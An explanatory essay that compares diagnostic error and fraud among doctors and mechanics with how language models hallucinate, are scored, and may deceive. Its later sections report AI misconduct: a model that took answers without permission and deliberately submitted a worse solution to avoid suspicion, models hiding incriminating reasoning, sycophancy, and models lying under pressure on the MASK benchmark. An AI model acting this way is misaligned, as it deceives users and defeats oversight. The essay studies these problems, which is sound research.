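|---|---|---|---|
| Two problems present | Looked for the second | 52% | 48% |
| Only one problem present | Reported a second that did not exist | 64% | 77% |
| Rare illness that resembles a common one | Named the rare illness | 45% | 45% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. In both groups, students reported a nonexistent second problem at least as readily as they looked for a real one. Telling such students to keep searching could therefore produce false alarms as well as correct diagnoses.

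The study could reliably detect only a large effect of about 20 percentage points, and it assigned students by the dates of their hospital placement, not at random. A single seminar may also be too little practice. Still, a randomised trial by O'Sullivan and Schofield, *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, was also disappointing. It tested an online tool that doctors used while they worked on cases. Monash Health (2020), apparently describing this trial, reports no measurable overall effect on bias, though interviews suggested that the tool improved the doctors' reasoning.

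Supporters read the evidence more favourably. In their review, *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016) found consistent benefits from cognitive forcing and guided reflection. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture plan for young emergency doctors, calls the results mixed but says they tend to show a benefit across various outcome measures. The choice of measure matters because, after a course, a doctor may be able to define premature closure but still miss as many heart attacks as before.

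### Reflecting on the case

In structured reflection, the doctor re-examines the patient's findings rather than checking a list of biases. Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, tested it on 36 hospital doctors in Rotterdam, half in the first year of specialist training and half in the second. The doctors first evaluated six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new ones, four of which looked like earlier cases but had different causes. Finally, they went through those four again using structured reflection. The highest possible score was 4.

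| Year of training | Quick diagnosis, no similar earlier case | Quick diagnosis, similar earlier case | Similar earlier case, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Second | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |

The earlier cases misled the second-year doctors, and reflection restored about three quarters of the accuracy they had lost. The first-year doctors were not misled and did better on the cases that resembled earlier ones, so a little experience may have made the second-year doctors more vulnerable to this bias.

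Because reflection always came second, some of the improvement may have come from just seeing the case again. But a second look alone seems to achieve little. When Monteiro and colleagues let doctors in training choose which of their quick diagnoses to review, the doctors changed only 8 percent of the wrong ones.

In the Rotterdam experiment, the researchers decided which cases the doctors should reconsider. On a ward, the doctor has to decide for herself, and a patient with apparent indigestion may seem the least in need of a second look. According to Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), an editorial published with the study similarly objected that reflection takes time and is practical only if doctors use it selectively, but nobody had shown how to tell when a mental shortcut is about to cause an error.

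*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of 29 controlled studies with 2,732 participants. After three studies that let participants train with the tool first were excluded, the average gain in accuracy was 0.20 standard deviations, which means a typical doctor using a tool would do better than about 58 percent of doctors without one. Staal and colleagues consider this gain small but clinically important. They found no feature of the tools or users that led to larger gains, and called for more tests in everyday practice.

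### When the answer is not on the list

A checklist of possible diagnoses supplies some of the knowledge that Norman thinks is missing, but it may distract the doctor if it leaves out the right answer. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested checklists with and without the right answer on 90 medical students in Berlin. Each student could order any of 30 tests to diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. One group just gave a diagnosis. A second had to write down and rank the alternatives as they worked. A third did the same with a list of 17 illnesses, which included the right answer for only three of the six patients. The researchers warned this group that the answer might not be on the list.

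| Condition | Correct diagnoses | Time per patient | Confidence out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 49% | 2 min 59 s | 59 |
| Instruction to write down alternatives | 53% | 3 min 28 s | 65 |
| List that includes the answer | 75% | 3 min 52 s | 73 |
| List that omits the answer | 43% | 4 min 20 s | 68 |

Just telling students to think of alternatives, which is close to what a time-out does, made no significant difference. The complete list helped a great deal. The fall from 49 to 43 percent with the incomplete list could be due to chance. Even if it was real, the lists would have done more good than harm as long as they included the right answer more than about one time in five. A list of common and dangerous causes should easily exceed that rate.

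More worryingly, students with the incomplete list were significantly more confident than students without help, but no more accurate. A patient who judges a doctor by how sure she sounds would therefore trust her more after she had used a list that left out the correct diagnosis.

Other trials of checklists have had mixed results. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* describes two Canadian studies in which checklists improved heart diagnoses. *Diagnostic Errors* found no significant benefit from checklists or extra time among surgical trainees. In *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists*, therapists who used checklists for mental disorders were less likely to diagnose a disorder the patient did not have, but they may have missed more real disorders. They, too, became more confident. Checklists of diagnostic criteria like these make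 doctors more reluctant to diagnose an illness, unlike lists of possible causes, which give them more illnesses to consider.

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, says that checklists seem to help beginners more than experts, and to help more with difficult cases than with simple ones, though the evidence is not conclusive. It adds that most trials may overstate the benefit because they used students or young doctors, chose hard cases and made everyone use the checklist.

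### Computer suggestions in emergency departments

A computer can tailor the list to the patient. *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) tested the program Isabel Pro on 1,204 patients in four Swiss emergency departments. The doctor entered the patient's symptoms straight after the examination, and the program suggested illnesses to consider. Each department alternated between periods with and without the program.

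A diagnosis counted as risky if the patient unexpectedly went into intensive care within a day or if, within two weeks, the patient needed unplanned care, received a different diagnosis or died. This happened to 18 percent of patients both with and without the program. Given the size of the trial, the true rate with the program could be about 14 to 22 percent. Doctors' diagnoses later changed for 7 percent of patients with the program and 9 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

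The program's lists were probably not the main problem. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* combined earlier tests of Isabel and found that it listed the right diagnosis 89 percent of the time. But doctors in the Swiss trial do not seem to have kept more possibilities open when they used the program. They recorded no alternative to their main diagnosis for 79 percent of patients with it and 78 percent without it.

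Hautz and colleagues point out that a written test case contains all the relevant facts, while an emergency doctor has to collect them one at a time, with frequent interruptions. If she never asks about jaw pain, she cannot enter it into the program. In the trial, a senior doctor also discussed every patient with the treating doctor, which may already have caught the mistakes the program would have prevented. The trial did not include chest pain, because hospitals already have well-defined procedures for it.

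Diagnostic programs can also give bad advice. *Accuracy and usability of a diagnostic decision support system* reports a trial of Ada, another such program, with 102 medical students and three cases of rheumatic disease. Ada gave no significant benefit, and it often rated wrong diagnoses as more probable than right ones. In the hardest case, it ranked the correct diagnosis first only 4 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for students working without it.

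The Swiss trial, which ended in June 2023, tested a program that only lists illnesses. Hautz and colleagues say systems that explain their suggestions or question the doctor might work differently. Current AI models can do both, so the trial's result should not be taken to show how well they work.

### Why surgical checklists are different

The best-known medical checklist is for operations. Before the surgeon makes the first cut, the team confirms the patient's identity, the procedure and the place to cut, and checks that any antibiotics the patient needs have been given. Before the patient leaves the operating room, the team counts the instruments and sponges.

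In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that after hospitals in eight cities around the world introduced such a checklist, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients, and complications from 11 to 7 percent. But in 2014, Urbach and colleagues reported no significant improvement in surgical outcomes after 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists. The death rate was 0.71 percent before and 0.65 percent after.

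Neither study had a control group of hospitals without a checklist, so other changes could have affected both results. The Ontario hospitals also had fewer deaths and complications to prevent. A team can fill in a checklist without doing what it says, and this may be more common when the hospital has to adopt one than when staff want to make it work.

Diagnostic checklists may not save lives even if surgical ones do. A surgical checklist keeps the team from forgetting steps it already knows it has to take, and anyone in the room can see whether the patient has had his antibiotics. A doctor with a chest-pain checklist does not yet know which of the listed diagnoses is right, or whether any of them is. If she ticks "heart attack considered", a colleague cannot tell from the tick whether she asked the right questions or understood the replies.

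### Time and false alarms

In the Berlin experiment, lists lengthened the work on each patient by about 30 to 45 percent. An extra minute per patient adds up in a crowded emergency department, though it may be worth it for a correct diagnosis. The doctor may also not be paid for the extra time. In the Swiss trial, nurses were told to remind doctors to use the program, at least twice if necessary, but doctors still did not use it for 40 patients.

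False alarms may be a bigger problem than the time a checklist takes. Suppose doctors test all 1,000 of the patients who seem to have indigestion, and the blood tests detect 29 of the 30 heart attacks but also give a false alarm for 5 percent of the other patients. About 49 people will then stay in hospital for further tests they do not need, which most people would accept in order to find 29 heart attacks. Suppose the checklist also includes an illness that only one of the 1,000 has, and the scan for it has the same false alarm rate. Finding that one patient would mean about 50 false alarms.

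Doctors therefore should not test for everything on a list. A few questions and a quick examination can rule out most of the listed illnesses for most patients. AHRQ warns that checklists can lead to more laboratory tests and scans, although neither Kämmer and colleagues nor Hautz and colleagues found a clear increase. The Berlin students had little room to order more, because those without any help already ordered 24 of the 30 available tests. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may be more tempted to order extra tests, since a written list of illnesses she considered but did not test for could be used against her in court.

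### Why a checklist does not stop a cheat

All these tools depend on the expert wanting the right answer. A prompt to consider loose plugs does nothing to stop a mechanic who has already found one but wants to sell a control unit. She can tick the box and still lie to the client. A long list of possible faults may even help her by giving her more plausible reasons for expensive work.

A checklist alone does little about a mechanic who skips the test drive, because she can fill it in at her desk. It may work if somebody collects it and compares it with the car. In the American repair chain that Jackson and Schneider studied, mechanics did more repairs after their managers began to collect inspection checklists, which was a form of supervision as much as a memory aid.

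The mechanic who makes the drive but misreads the recording has the most to gain from a checklist, provided it states that a voltage drop at the plug means a bad contact. She would not learn that from a general reminder to beware of first impressions.

A time-out could in principle help the mechanic who did everything well and got a misleading reading, but nothing would prompt her to take one. The new control unit seems to have fixed the stalling, so neither she nor the owner has any reason to ask what else could have been wrong.

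## How training produces AI systems that are confident and wrong

Checklists and payment schemes are meant for experts who already have habits and motives. An AI adviser gets its habits from the company that trains it. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is trained in two stages, and either can lead it to give wrong answers confidently. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in post-training developers adjust it by rewarding good answers.

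Engineers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Learning to predict text

During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or part of a word in an enormous collection of text. It gives every possible continuation a probability, and training adjusts the model to give more probability to the one that actually followed. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability goes to "Paris", because many documents say so. After "Adam Kalai was born on", the model has learned that a date should follow but may have had no chance to learn which one. It spreads the probability over many dates and produces one of them as fluently as it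 produces "Paris".

Kalai and colleagues prove that such errors arise even if every training document is true. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Suppose someone mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of random false ones, and counts the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. Then, roughly,

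**share of the model's own statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of the mixed statements it misjudges.**

For birthdays that never appeared in training, the model can only guess whether a given date is true. It guesses wrong about half the time, so nearly every such birthday it writes will be wrong. The exact formula subtracts two terms from this estimate. The first is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with the 364 wrong dates for each birthday. The second is small when the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often statements are true.

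Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. The number of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many are missing from it, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model can be expected to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

This does not explain every hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 version of the paper, notes that models have often invented references to books and articles, although real titles usually appear in many places. It attributes these errors to neural networks storing titles less reliably than databases do. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because language models process text in chunks rather than letter by letter.

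The theory's definition of truth can also be narrow. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier framework behind this work, a "fact" is a statement that belongs to the source of the training text. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

Hallucination is not inevitable, however. A program could answer questions from a fixed list, use a calculator for arithmetic, and say "I don't know" to everything else, and it would never hallucinate. Post-training could in principle teach a language model similar restraint.

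### Rewards for graded answers

In post-training, the model answers many questions, people or programs grade the answers, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This removes some errors, such as common misconceptions. But if the grader gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

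Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on benchmarks, the public tests on which companies compare their models. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave very little. A developer who chooses between two versions of a model by their scores will tend to choose the one that guesses.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers.

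| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini wins if only right answers count, although its extra two right answers per hundred questions come with 49 extra wrong ones.

Most of this difference comes from behaviour rather than knowledge. In a similar test for the 2026 paper, GPT-5-mini was wrong 21 percent of the time under ordinary instructions. When told always to make its best guess, it was wrong 77 percent of the time, about as often as o4-mini.

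Post-training can also damage calibration. According to OpenAI's data, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model using rewards. This fits the argument about guessing but does not prove that right-or-wrong grading caused the decline.

### Making a wrong answer cost something

The proposed remedy is to charge for wrong answers and state the charge in the question. Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t). If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

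**p − (1−p) × t/(1−t),**

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) Out of four answers that are each 75 percent likely to be right, three earn a point and one costs three points, so answering gains nothing on average.

Suppose a model is sure to get 60 of 100 questions right and has a 30 percent chance on each of the other 40. If it guesses on those 40, it will on average get 12 right and 28 wrong.

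| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Score if it always answers | Score if it answers only the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 44 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −12 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −180 | 60 |

The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong guess about an acronym matters less than one about how many people a lift can carry.

In February 2026, the researchers tested how the scoring affects a simple safeguard. Four models answered each of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. Each model then compared its two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. This is like asking the same mechanic twice and acting only if the answers agree. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores.

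| Model | Right without safeguard | Right with safeguard | Wrong without safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard prevented more wrong answers than right ones, but every model would look worse for using it in a ranking that counted only right answers. When the question included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty.

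The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they were still not cautious enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question. Ordinary users also seldom say how sure they want the adviser to be.

### Why truthful confidence is not enough

A client could ask an expert for a probability instead of asking them to answer or abstain. Suppose a mechanic reports a probability q that the control unit has failed, and pays (1−q)² if it has and q² if it has not. If she believes the chance is 80 percent, reporting 80 percent costs her 0.16 on average, while claiming certainty would cost 0.20 and reporting 50 percent would cost 0.25. A rule that makes the truthful report the best one is called a proper scoring rule. Pretraining uses another such rule, based on the logarithm of the probability,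 which helps explain why pretrained models tend to be well calibrated.

But an expert can report her confidence truthfully without examining the case. In the negligence example, 80 of every 100 cars with a certain fault code needed a new control unit. A mechanic who only reads the code and reports 80 percent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but she doesn't know which 20 cars have a loose plug.

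The test drive in that example reveals 16 of the 20 loose plugs. After it, the mechanic could be certain about those 16 cars and about 95 percent sure that each of the others needed a new unit. Her average payment would fall from 0.16 to 0.04, a saving of 0.12 per car, but the drive costs 0.5, so she will skip it unless the payments are more than four times as large. Economists would recognise this as delegated expertise. The scoring rule gives her a reason to report truthfully with or without the drive, but the drive is worthwhile only if the stakes are large enough, and no scoring rule would give her the skill to read the recording.

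Good calibration alone guarantees even less than a good score under such a rule. In the extreme case from the 2026 paper, a model answers every question wrongly, reports zero confidence each time, and so has a calibration error of zero. A model that is always right but reports zero confidence has the largest possible calibration error.

### Reasoning time as diagnostic effort

The AI counterpart of the test drive is the work a system does before it answers, such as reasoning through the problem, searching the web or testing code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning trains the company's models to produce a long internal chain of thought, in which they can try different strategies and recognise mistakes. This reasoning helps with some errors. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter and counted the Ds correctly. OpenAI's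 *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that early models that spent more time reasoning declined to answer more often, perhaps because reasoning helped them detect when they did not know the answer.

More reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by the independent company Artificial Analysis, lists the same models at several effort settings. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 percent of the questions correctly at its highest setting and 67 percent at the next highest. A search might find the missing fact, and OpenAI's figures show that its models hallucinate less when they can browse the web. But if the search fails, right-or-wrong grading still rewards the model for guessing.

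The developer of an AI adviser sets how much effort it makes by default. A business that builds a service on the model can raise or lower that setting, and so can some users. Within the setting, the developer's training influences how long the model reasons about a particular question.

The contract determines who pays for the model's reasoning. Customers who pay by the amount of text processed also pay for the reasoning, so the provider may earn more from unnecessary reasoning, which is an incentive to overtreat. Subscribers on a flat monthly fee pay the same for a quick guess as for a long search, so the provider saves money when the model does less, which is an incentive to shirk. The existence of these incentives does not show that any provider acts on them.

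The user sees the answer and sometimes the time it took or a summary of the reasoning, but these don't show whether the system checked the right thing. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a programmer's blog post, describes giving two models a coding task with a hidden flaw. DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned for almost four minutes and confidently produced a faulty program. GLM-5.2 found in 12 seconds that the request could not work as written. In this one example, a user who took longer reasoning as a sign of care would have trusted the wrong model.

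Even a system's full written reasoning may leave things out. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its chain of thought better than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. A list of web pages is easier to check, but like the old part a mechanic leaves in the trunk, it proves only that some work was done. The user still has to open the pages to find out whether they support the answer.

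An AI model's published scores may reflect more effort than the model puts into a user's request. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) says that OpenAI reported the highest score its model achieved at any effort setting. Someone using a lower setting could get worse answers than the model can produce, which would be an AI version of the know-do gap.

### Graders who cannot check the answer

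The penalty for wrong answers works only if the grader recognises them. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and "I don't know" scores 0, but the grader mistakes half of wrong answers for right ones. A wrong answer then loses 3 points half the time and earns 1 point the other half, for an average loss of 1. Answering now scores better on average than "I don't know" whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent, instead of 75. If the grader accepts more than three quarters of wrong answers, even an answer certain to be wrong scores better on average than "I don't know".

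Chen and colleagues found the same problem with liability, where penalties have to rise if clients can prove only some mistakes. But in training, the answers can also change to suit the grader. If wrong answers pass more often when they are long, detailed and confidently worded, training will reward those qualities along with accuracy. A human grader without specialist knowledge is like a patient who judges a doctor by how confident she sounds.

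Using another model as the grader does not remove the problem. The 2026 paper cites evidence that AI graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. It also examines WildBench, a benchmark in which models grade answers to real users' requests out of 10. The instructions give 5 or 6 to a fair answer with factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that does not help the user solve the problem. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer containing errors.

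Users and graders may also prefer answers that agree with them. Gubailovsky reports in the Russian article *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* that Stanford researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models over several generations. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three had worsened, including the tendency to agree with the user. Rewards from people who could not check the answers are a plausible cause, though the trend alone does not prove it.

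### How often current models are wrong

The best models have improved quickly on hard factual questions. On AA-Omniscience, a test covering subjects such as law, health and software, a model gains a point for each right answer, loses one for each wrong answer and loses nothing for declining to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, after the company had removed questions that had become too easy, the best score was 54.

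The two leading approaches in November 2026 were very different. These approximate figures follow from the published scores.

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score | Score if a wrong answer cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, highest effort | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 44 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than any other model. But when it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two thirds of the time, compared with 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. A client who can easily ask someone else would probably prefer Gemini, while one who can easily check the answer might prefer Claude.

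Artificial Analysis calls that 11 percent the hallucination rate. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so it does not measure how often the model's answers are wrong. In Artificial Analysis' September 2026 results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. A model can achieve that by declining to answer almost every question it does not know the answer to, even if it knows very little.

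A newer model can abstain less often than its predecessor. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, which left it with a slightly lower net score.

Errors are less common in everyday use because most people do not ask deliberately hard questions. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* gives OpenAI's results for thousands of prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations.

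| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

A response contains many claims, so even a low error rate per claim can leave one response in 17 with a major error. An AI grader with web access checked these answers and may have missed some mistakes. The result also depends on the test. *GPT‑5.2* (2025) cites other OpenAI figures in which the hallucination rates for the same three models were 16.8, 12.7 and 10.9 percent, so GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 rank in opposite order on the two tests.

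Blake reports in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (2026) that the factual error rate in OpenAI's internal tests fell from 53.6 to 16.7 percent with GPT-6.1 Terra at low reasoning effort.

According to the 2026 paper, most models on the leaderboard of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, had calibration errors above 70 percent in mid-2025. Models that were right less than 30 percent of the time often expressed near certainty in their answers.

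Models can also fail on easy questions. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that a model gets right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports a best score of 92.4 percent in December 2026. Consistency is a demanding standard because even a model that is right 99.9 percent of the time has only a 90 percent chance of answering a hundred times without a mistake.

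For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. It found many of the answers reliable, and none repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive topics. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, or described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A user who does not already know the rule cannot notice that kind of mistake.

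Gubailovsky reports that the newest models hardly ever invent references. Yet Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 American court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. (Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, not the 4.2 percent in Voss's title, and 4 percent for another model, Gemini 4 Argon.) The number of cases can rise while the error rate falls because more lawyers use AI, some use older models, and courts have learned to look for invented citations.

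## Whether the line between fraud and honest error applies to trained AI systems

A mechanic who gives wrong advice either believes it or doesn't, even if nobody else can find out which. It is less clear that there is a fact about whether a language model believes its answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts. This does not look like fraud, because a model that makes up a birthday is not hiding the real one. But an honest error is a wrong answer that the expert believes, and it would be odd to say that the model believed each date when it gave it.

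### What fraud would look like in a model

When the dishonest mechanic sells a new control unit to fix a loose plug, her fraud has four parts. She says something false, she does not believe it, she wants the owner to believe it, and she earns more if he does. (English law does not require the gain, but the economic models assume it.)

| Part of the fraud | Evidence in a mechanic | Evidence in an AI model |
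|---|---|---|
| False statement | The plug was loose | The answer differs from a known fact |
| Disbelief | She tells a colleague the truth | It answers correctly when it has no reason to lie, or its written reasoning contradicts its answer |
| Aim to mislead | She hides the recording from the test drive | It takes steps to avoid detection |
| Gain | Extra profit | A higher reward in training, or success at the task in its instructions |

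It is easy to show that a model's statement is false, but harder to show that the model knew it was false. A model's answers can change with the wording of a question, so one contradiction does not show that it knew better. Its written reasoning may provide more evidence but can leave things out. Researchers can also look for patterns in the model's internal activity. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In about 5 percent of the sampled episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was aware of being graded, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned it.

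An effort to avoid detection is the best evidence of intent to mislead. Højmark and colleagues also cite a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Gain is the hardest part of fraud to apply to trained AI systems. A mechanic keeps the extra profit from a bad recommendation, but a reward in training only changes how a model answers, and the money from the model's bad recommendations goes to whoever runs the service.

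### Three views of what a model is doing

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) defines belief and deception by what a system does. On this account, a system believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true, and would act differently if it had observed the opposite. It deceives someone if it intentionally causes them to believe something false that it does not believe itself. Roughly, it intends an effect if it would not have needed to act as it did if the effect were certain anyway. A mechanic who lies about a failed control unit meets this test for intent, because she would not need to lie if the owner were already convinced that the unit had failed.

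These definitions let us ask whether a model lied without deciding whether it is conscious, but they work only if its behaviour is consistent enough to reveal one belief. A mechanic who tells her colleague one thing and the owner another still has one opinion about the car. A model that gives two different answers may have learned two habits, one for each kind of question. In that case, nothing in its behaviour would make one answer its real belief and the other a lie.

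In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who keep track of the truth in order to hide it, and bullshitters, who do not care what the truth is. They argue that a language model produces text that sounds right whether or not it is true, so its correct answers come from the same indifference as its false ones. If a human expert made false statements with the same indifference, the law could treat them as fraud.

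But complete indifference to the truth is hard to reconcile with how models behave. Pretrained models tend to give true statements higher probabilities than false ones, and the four models in the 2026 test of scoring rules declined to answer more often when the penalty for a wrong answer was larger. A speaker who did not care about the truth could still learn to answer less often, but would have no way of knowing which answers to withhold.

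Liang and co-authors, in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), treat indifference to truth as a matter of degree. Their index is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement and whether it asserts that statement to a user. Suppose a model assigns high probability to two statements and low probability to two others. It scores 0 if it asserts only the probable ones and 1 if it asserts one of each. It also scores 0 if it asserts only the improbable ones, because a consistent liar pays as much attention to the truth as an honest speaker. Liang and co-authors found that training on human feedback made models more indifferent. However, the index measures indifference only if a model's probabilities are something like beliefs, and a critic of the idea that models can lie would deny that they are.

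A third view is that an AI system can neither lie nor be indifferent, because both require a mind with its own point of view. A misprinted railway timetable misleads passengers, but nobody would say it lied or was indifferent. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) accept that a model with no beliefs could not lie in the usual sense.

A wrong timetable shows the same wrong time to every reader, but a model may give the right answer to a student and the wrong one to a customer. That calls for a different remedy from ignorance, because more facts would help a model that gives everyone the wrong answer but not one that already gives the right answer when it has no reason not to. Researchers can measure this difference, whatever we call it.

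### Separating honesty from accuracy

Ren and colleagues' MASK test compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. It works much like the medical studies of the know-do gap.

One example is the claim that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent (it was 11.4 percent). The researchers ask the model about this neutrally three times, then ask two indirect questions on the same point. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. A separate prompt gives the model a reason to say the opposite, such as a request for a press statement for someone who wants the rate to look low. Another model then identifies which version each answer asserts, and a program compares them.

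| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate belief? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 percent | Above 5 percent | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5 percent | Below 5 percent | Yes | No |
| Below 5 percent | Below 5 percent | No | Yes |
| Below 5 percent | Above 5 percent | No | No |

If the true rate is above 5 percent, a model that believes it is below 5 percent and says so has made an honest error. If the model holds that belief but answers "above", it has lied, even though its answer is true. Tests that only compare answers with the facts would reward the lie and penalise the honest error.

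The benchmark has about 1,500 examples. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure these examples put on a model. Some prompts ask for invented statistics or disinformation, some supply a half-written draft that contains falsehoods, and some push the model to defend a falsehood it has already told.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten whose results they list individually, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 27 percent of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63 percent. GPT-4o lied on 45 percent. No model in their main comparison was explicitly honest more than 46 percent of the time. When the models neither lied nor were explicitly honest, they evaded the question, refused, or had no consistent belief.

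Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest. The rank correlation with computing power was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. The way the researchers count lies may explain part of the negative correlation. They do not count a model as lying if its neutral answers are inconsistent. Smaller models are inconsistent more often, so some may look honest only because they have no clear belief to contradict.

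As a check, the researchers removed the pressure after GPT-4o had answered and asked it whether its answers were true. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 84 percent of the cases where that verdict was clearly honest or clearly dishonest. This is limited evidence that the model knew it had lied, because the follow-up is close to another neutral question and the model may have worked out the correct answer afresh.

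The benchmark also does not test for an aim to mislead. Ren and colleagues wrote the prompts so that a false answer could plausibly deceive somebody, and they treat the intent as part of the situation. But a model that writes a false press statement at the user's request is not deceiving the user. It may be helping the user deceive other people, or just following instructions without regard to who will read the result.

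Lies of omission do not count either. A garage's chatbot that recommends a new control unit and never mentions the loose plug would pass, as long as everything it said about the unit was true. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence of how often current models lie.

Adding an instruction to be "honest and truthful" raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models only a little, by 12 and 9 percentage points. Adjusting the models' internal representations raised the scores by 7 and 13 points.

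### Answers that please a grader

A garage owner might praise mechanics for quick, confident diagnoses and never check whether they are right. After a year, one mechanic might sincerely believe that a certain fault code always means a failed control unit, because nobody has corrected her. Another might give the same diagnosis because he has noticed that the owner likes to hear it. Only the second mechanic would change his advice if the owner's tastes changed.

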